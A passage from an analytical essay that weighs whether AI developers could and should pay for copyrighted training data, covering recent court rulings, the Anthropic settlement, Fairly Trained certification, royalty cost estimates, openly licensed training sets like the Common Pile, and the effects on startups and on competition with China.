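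On 29 September the same court upheld the ruling against Ross, in the first US appeals decision on AI training. It held that 2,243 Westlaw headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that training a rival to Westlaw on them was not fair use. The ruling counts against a16z's argument that copying is fair when the finished technology has non-infringing outputs, because Ross's tool answered questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, rather than with the headnotes. Madigan (2026) titled his post for the Copyright Alliance *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Fair use is also harder to defend for a tool built to replace one database than for a general chatbot.

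Earlier that month, the Justice Department had sided with the developers in a statement filed in the OpenAI litigation, calling Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed". IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) explains that the statement addressed only training and left open how developers acquire and store their data and what happens when outputs reproduce protected work. Almost a year before, in October 2025, Chamber of Progress had asked for this kind of intervention. Newton-Rex called the request "astonishingly brazen" and took it as a sign that AI companies feared losing in court. A16z had made a similar request in March 2025.

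Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled the question as of 5 November 2026. So far the investors' reading looks better than their harshest critics allowed, at least for books that a developer acquired lawfully, but it looks poor for pirated libraries and for products meant to replace their source.

If the courts eventually side with developers in every case, investors will have read the law correctly, but their expectations will not be the reason the law favors developers. Alsup's ruling would be just as sound, or unsound, if nobody had invested in Anthropic. Investors' good faith is also hard to bring into the fair use analysis itself, because in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court doubted that even a copier's bad faith matters to fair use.

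The argument from investors' expectations is needed only if developers lose on fair use. Its defenders would then have to explain why investors who misjudged the law should keep the benefit of their mistake, even though this would limit the rights of creators who understood the law correctly. The filing does not include that explanation, and no court victory on fair use provides one.

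## Whether paying for training data would stop AI development

Andreessen Horowitz also argued on practical grounds that developers could not pay for their training data even if the law required it. Newton-Rex argued the opposite in his TED talk *How AI Models Steal Creative Work* (2024). He said AI companies need people, computing power and data. He added that they sometimes spend a million dollars on one engineer and up to a billion on one model, but expect to take the data for free.

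The comparison is a good answer to companies that say they can't afford to pay for training data. It does less to show that they owe anything, because businesses use many valuable things without paying, such as facts and expired patents. If training is fair use, the same applies to training on copyrighted works. The comparison also doesn't show how much the data would cost.

Newton-Rex is flexible about how creators are paid but insists on their consent. His non-profit, Fairly Trained, argues that creators who can refuse consent are also in a position to ask for money or credit.

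A statutory licence would apparently not meet Newton-Rex's standard, however well it paid, because owners could not refuse. Andreessen Horowitz's cost estimate is for that kind of scheme, where the developer pays for everything it uses. Under Newton-Rex's rule, a developer who can't find an owner or agree a price has to leave the work out, which reduces the bill but also the amount of training data.

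### How Fairly Trained certifies models

A developer can get a certificate if all its training data falls into four categories, set out in Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*:

- material that someone with the necessary rights supplied for training under a contract
- material under an open licence that suits the use
- material in the public domain worldwide
- material the developer owns

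The same rules apply to any outside model the developer builds on and any model it uses to generate synthetic data. Otherwise, a company could train one model on scraped books and use its output to train a second, "clean" one.

Applicants must also check their suppliers' rights and keep records of what went into each model. The certificate depends heavily on the company's own account of its data, because Fairly Trained reviews a written submission. It repeats the review every year. A company with revenue under $100,000 pays $150 to apply and $500 a year, while one with more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. A licence from a record label or stock library counts as consent, even if the individual musician never agreed. Fairly Trained acknowledges that creators disagree about this and doesn't claim to have settled it.

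Fairly Trained had certified 18 companies by October 2024. An undated list on its website names 13, of which 11 make music or other sound. The other two are Voicemod, which changes people's voices, and KL3M, the first large language model to get a certificate. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* announces a certificate for the voice and instrument models of Kits AI, one of Andreessen Horowitz's music investments. Kits AI pays the artists in its voice library for each download.

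### What the royalties would add up to

Andreessen Horowitz based its estimate of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year on billions of works, but did not give a price for each. The price makes an enormous difference, as does the number of works a developer really needs:

| Yearly price per work | 5 billion works | 500 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 | $5 billion | $500 million |
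| 10 cents | $500 million | $50 million |

For 5 billion works, the total would reach $20 billion a year only at a price of $4 per work. A sensible scheme would pay more for a novel than for a customer review, so one average price is a poor guide to what it would cost. At 10 cents a work, the total would be $500 million, half of what Newton-Rex says a company may spend on a single model. These totals assume one payment per work. If ten developers each had to pay, together they would owe ten times as much.

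Research on the value of training data gives the firm some support. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the cost of hiring people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that the writers typed 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earned $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. For three of the ten companies they examined, it would exceed a year's revenue.

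That is the cost of replacing the text, which is very different from the price of a licence. A novelist has already written the book, mostly for human readers, and can license it to several developers without writing it again. Kandpal and Raffel favour paying the writers and suggest royalties as one way, because developers would owe a share of revenue only when a model earns money.

### What AI companies have paid

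The largest known payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved it on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). It covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before legal fees. Authors and publishers then divide the money for each book.

Anthropic paid $3,000 a work to settle claims that it had downloaded and copied books from pirate libraries, so the figure is not the price of a training licence. The company faced statutory damages of at least $750 a work if it lost. The settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025, gives Anthropic no right to use the books in future, and requires it to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic also told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on those two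 pirated collections. At $3,000 each, 5 billion works would cost $15 trillion, but nobody is proposing to pay that rate for blog posts.

Actual licence prices are harder to find, because most companies keep them private. HarperCollins confirmed in November 2024 that it had agreed to license some of its non-fiction to an AI company. Authors who opted in were to receive $2,500 a title for a three-year licence, half of the $5,000 fee. At $5,000 a title, licensing as many books as the Anthropic settlement covers would cost about $2.4 billion for three years. A large technology company could afford this, but very few startups could. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for a licence that also lets Amazon show Times material in its products.

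Licensing also offers less famous creators some money, but not much so far. The music company LANDR lets independent musicians opt in to licensing their catalogues to AI companies. Sound On Sound reports that LANDR planned to make its first payouts in 2026 and set aside $1 million for advances. Lawsuits have pushed some larger companies into deals. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes settlements that led to joint music services trained only on licensed catalogues. It also describes multi-year agreements between image libraries and AI developers.

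Newton-Rex counted 27 major deals in the year before his talk. They show that rights holders will sell and AI companies will buy, at least when the collection is large. But Andreessen Horowitz had already conceded this in 2023 and dismissed it as irrelevant. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* still describes the market for licensing British works to AI developers as being at an early stage.

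### Models trained on open data

Andreessen Horowitz said in its filing that training on vast amounts of largely copyrighted content is "the only practical way" to have generative models. If that is right, nobody can build a useful model entirely from material they have permission to use.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, put this to the test for text. They gathered eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed writing from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. After removing duplicates and poor-quality text they had about 1.8 terabytes left. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding for the more heavily trained Comma and three models trained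 on unlicensed text:

| Model | Tokens in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Meta had released Llama 2 three months before the firm sent its filing, so "the only practical way" was too strong even by the standards of 2023, at least for small models. But Comma scored 49.8 on exam-style questions across many subjects, far behind Qwen3's 77.0. Kandpal and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because Qwen3 had 18 times as much training.

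It is unclear whether a bigger budget would let Comma catch up, because good open text is scarce. The filtered collection has roughly 460 billion tokens, so the researchers had to train the model on much of it repeatedly, some of it up to 16 times. More open text will become available, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but Qwen3 was trained on nearly 80 times as many tokens as the filtered collection contains.

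The kind of text used for training also matters. Comma did badly on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday description, scoring 64.4 against 76.2 for Llama 2. The researchers note that success on this test depends on material such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. This material is close to the blog posts and social media threads that the firm thought nobody could license, and training on it seems to help models in ways that training on patents and court decisions doesn't.

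Later projects have stayed small. *MixtureVitae* (2025) presents a 211-billion-token dataset that beat earlier permissively licensed collections, but some of its text is "risk-mitigated" rather than expressly licensed. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the Common Pile. Qwen3 8B is itself a small model, well behind the leading commercial systems of 2026. No company appears to have built a system of that rank without unlicensed text.

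Newton-Rex told his TED audience that licensing would slow companies down, but that they would end up with models "just as capable, just as powerful". This is still a prediction for language models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes his more careful comments to the 2023 inquiry, in which he accepted that the best text models still needed a very large amount of data but doubted that they always would. His case is much stronger for music and images, where a few libraries hold large collections and can license them in one deal. Stable Audio was one example, and Adobe and Getty Images both say they trained their image generators on material they had permission to use.

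None of this tests whether developers can pay for data at scale, because the Common Pile was free. Its contributors may not have had AI in mind when they chose an open licence.

### Untraceable owners and tiny payments

The Anthropic settlement is a useful test of whether copyright owners can be found. The administrator reached rights holders for 99.5% of the listed works, and owners filed claims for 440,490 of them, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Those results are far better than one would expect from the music system to which the firm had compared AI licensing. But these were published books with registered copyrights, which are among the easiest works to trace, and the $3,000 payment gave owners a good reason to file claims.

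Paying the owners of web pages is much harder. Most pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, as Kandpal and Raffel point out, and a developer needs more than a name to send a payment. At 10 cents a work, a developer can afford the royalties, but finding and paying the owner of a forum post could easily cost more than the 10 cents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, told the Copyright Office that licensing could lead to a "worst of both worlds", costing enough to exclude small developers while still paying creators next to nothing.

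Newton-Rex replies that small payments are normal in many licensing markets and that creators still want them. He is probably right about musicians, who are used to collecting fractions of a cent per stream through an intermediary. His argument is less convincing for someone who once wrote a product review. He also argues that developers can combine licensed collections with public domain and synthetic data, which in effect means training without such reviews.

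The U.S. Copyright Office found that voluntary licensing was growing, but that it was unclear how far it could work for every kind of material or meet all the industry's needs. The Office preferred to let the market develop and have government step in only if the market fails, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Ingesting the U.S. Copyright Office's AI Report*, a tech industry commentary. For sectors where voluntary deals prove unworkable, the Office suggested considering extended collective licensing, which would cover copyright owners who never signed up. Spain proposed such a scheme for AI in 2024 and then withdrew it.

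Story, the startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed through its crypto arm, is trying to make licensing easier by having owners register their works on a blockchain, with terms that software can read. An AI company could then get permission without negotiating. If the system works, it would remove much of the cost of small deals, but it wouldn't help with the billions of existing posts whose authors will never register them.

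### Startups and researchers

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop AI development. He reasoned that companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from the technology, and would find a way to pay for copyrighted works if they needed them as badly as they claimed. He did not estimate the cost. His reasoning fits Meta well, but it doesn't address Andreessen Horowitz's point that a startup has no such income.

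The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has no investments in AI startups, shares the firm's concern that licensing would favour the largest companies. Kandpal and Raffel reach a similar conclusion about paying in advance, even though they want creators to be paid. Most startups already cannot afford the computing power to train the most advanced models, so data fees would raise an existing barrier. The fees could do more harm to small companies that can now afford to train modest models.

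Newton-Rex replied in his TED talk that small startups are the ones bothering to license all their data, and that they often do it by sharing revenue instead of paying a large fee up front. The companies on Fairly Trained's list support this for music, but they are weak evidence about a startup that wants to build a general language model and would have to make deals with thousands of publishers.

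He also argues that unlicensed training is closing the web to newcomers. He cites a study of 14,000 websites in which the share of the most valuable sites that restrict AI use rose from 3% to between 20% and 33% in one year. A company that scraped those sites before they added restrictions has an advantage over one that starts now. This is a good point against the firm, whose case for startups assumes that the web will stay open.

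Researchers are harder to accommodate. A university has no revenue to share, and the computer scientists' association ACM doubted that public funders would pay for contacting every copyright owner. Meta raised a related problem, that it cannot track what other people do with the models it gives away. Lawmakers could exempt non-commercial research or charge developers according to their size. A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would consider the developer's size when setting payments.

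### Competition from China

A US licensing rule would not stop a developer in China from training on American books without paying. The firm's concern about Chinese competition had a real basis, since Qwen3, which easily outperformed Comma, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Newton-Rex did not discuss China in his TED talk.

Chinese developers aren't completely free to train on copyrighted work either. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that China has issued rules on training data, and that a court in Hangzhou held an AI platform responsible for a model made to generate Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. But that court treated training aimed at one character differently from training in general, and as of May 2025 no Chinese court appeared to have ruled on a claim against a developer for training a large general-purpose model.

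How much paying would hurt American companies again depends on the price. A bill of $500 million a year, spread across the industry, is unlikely to decide the competition with China, while $50 billion a year might. Having to leave out all the data that nobody can license could hurt American companies more than paying, if Chinese companies keep training on it.
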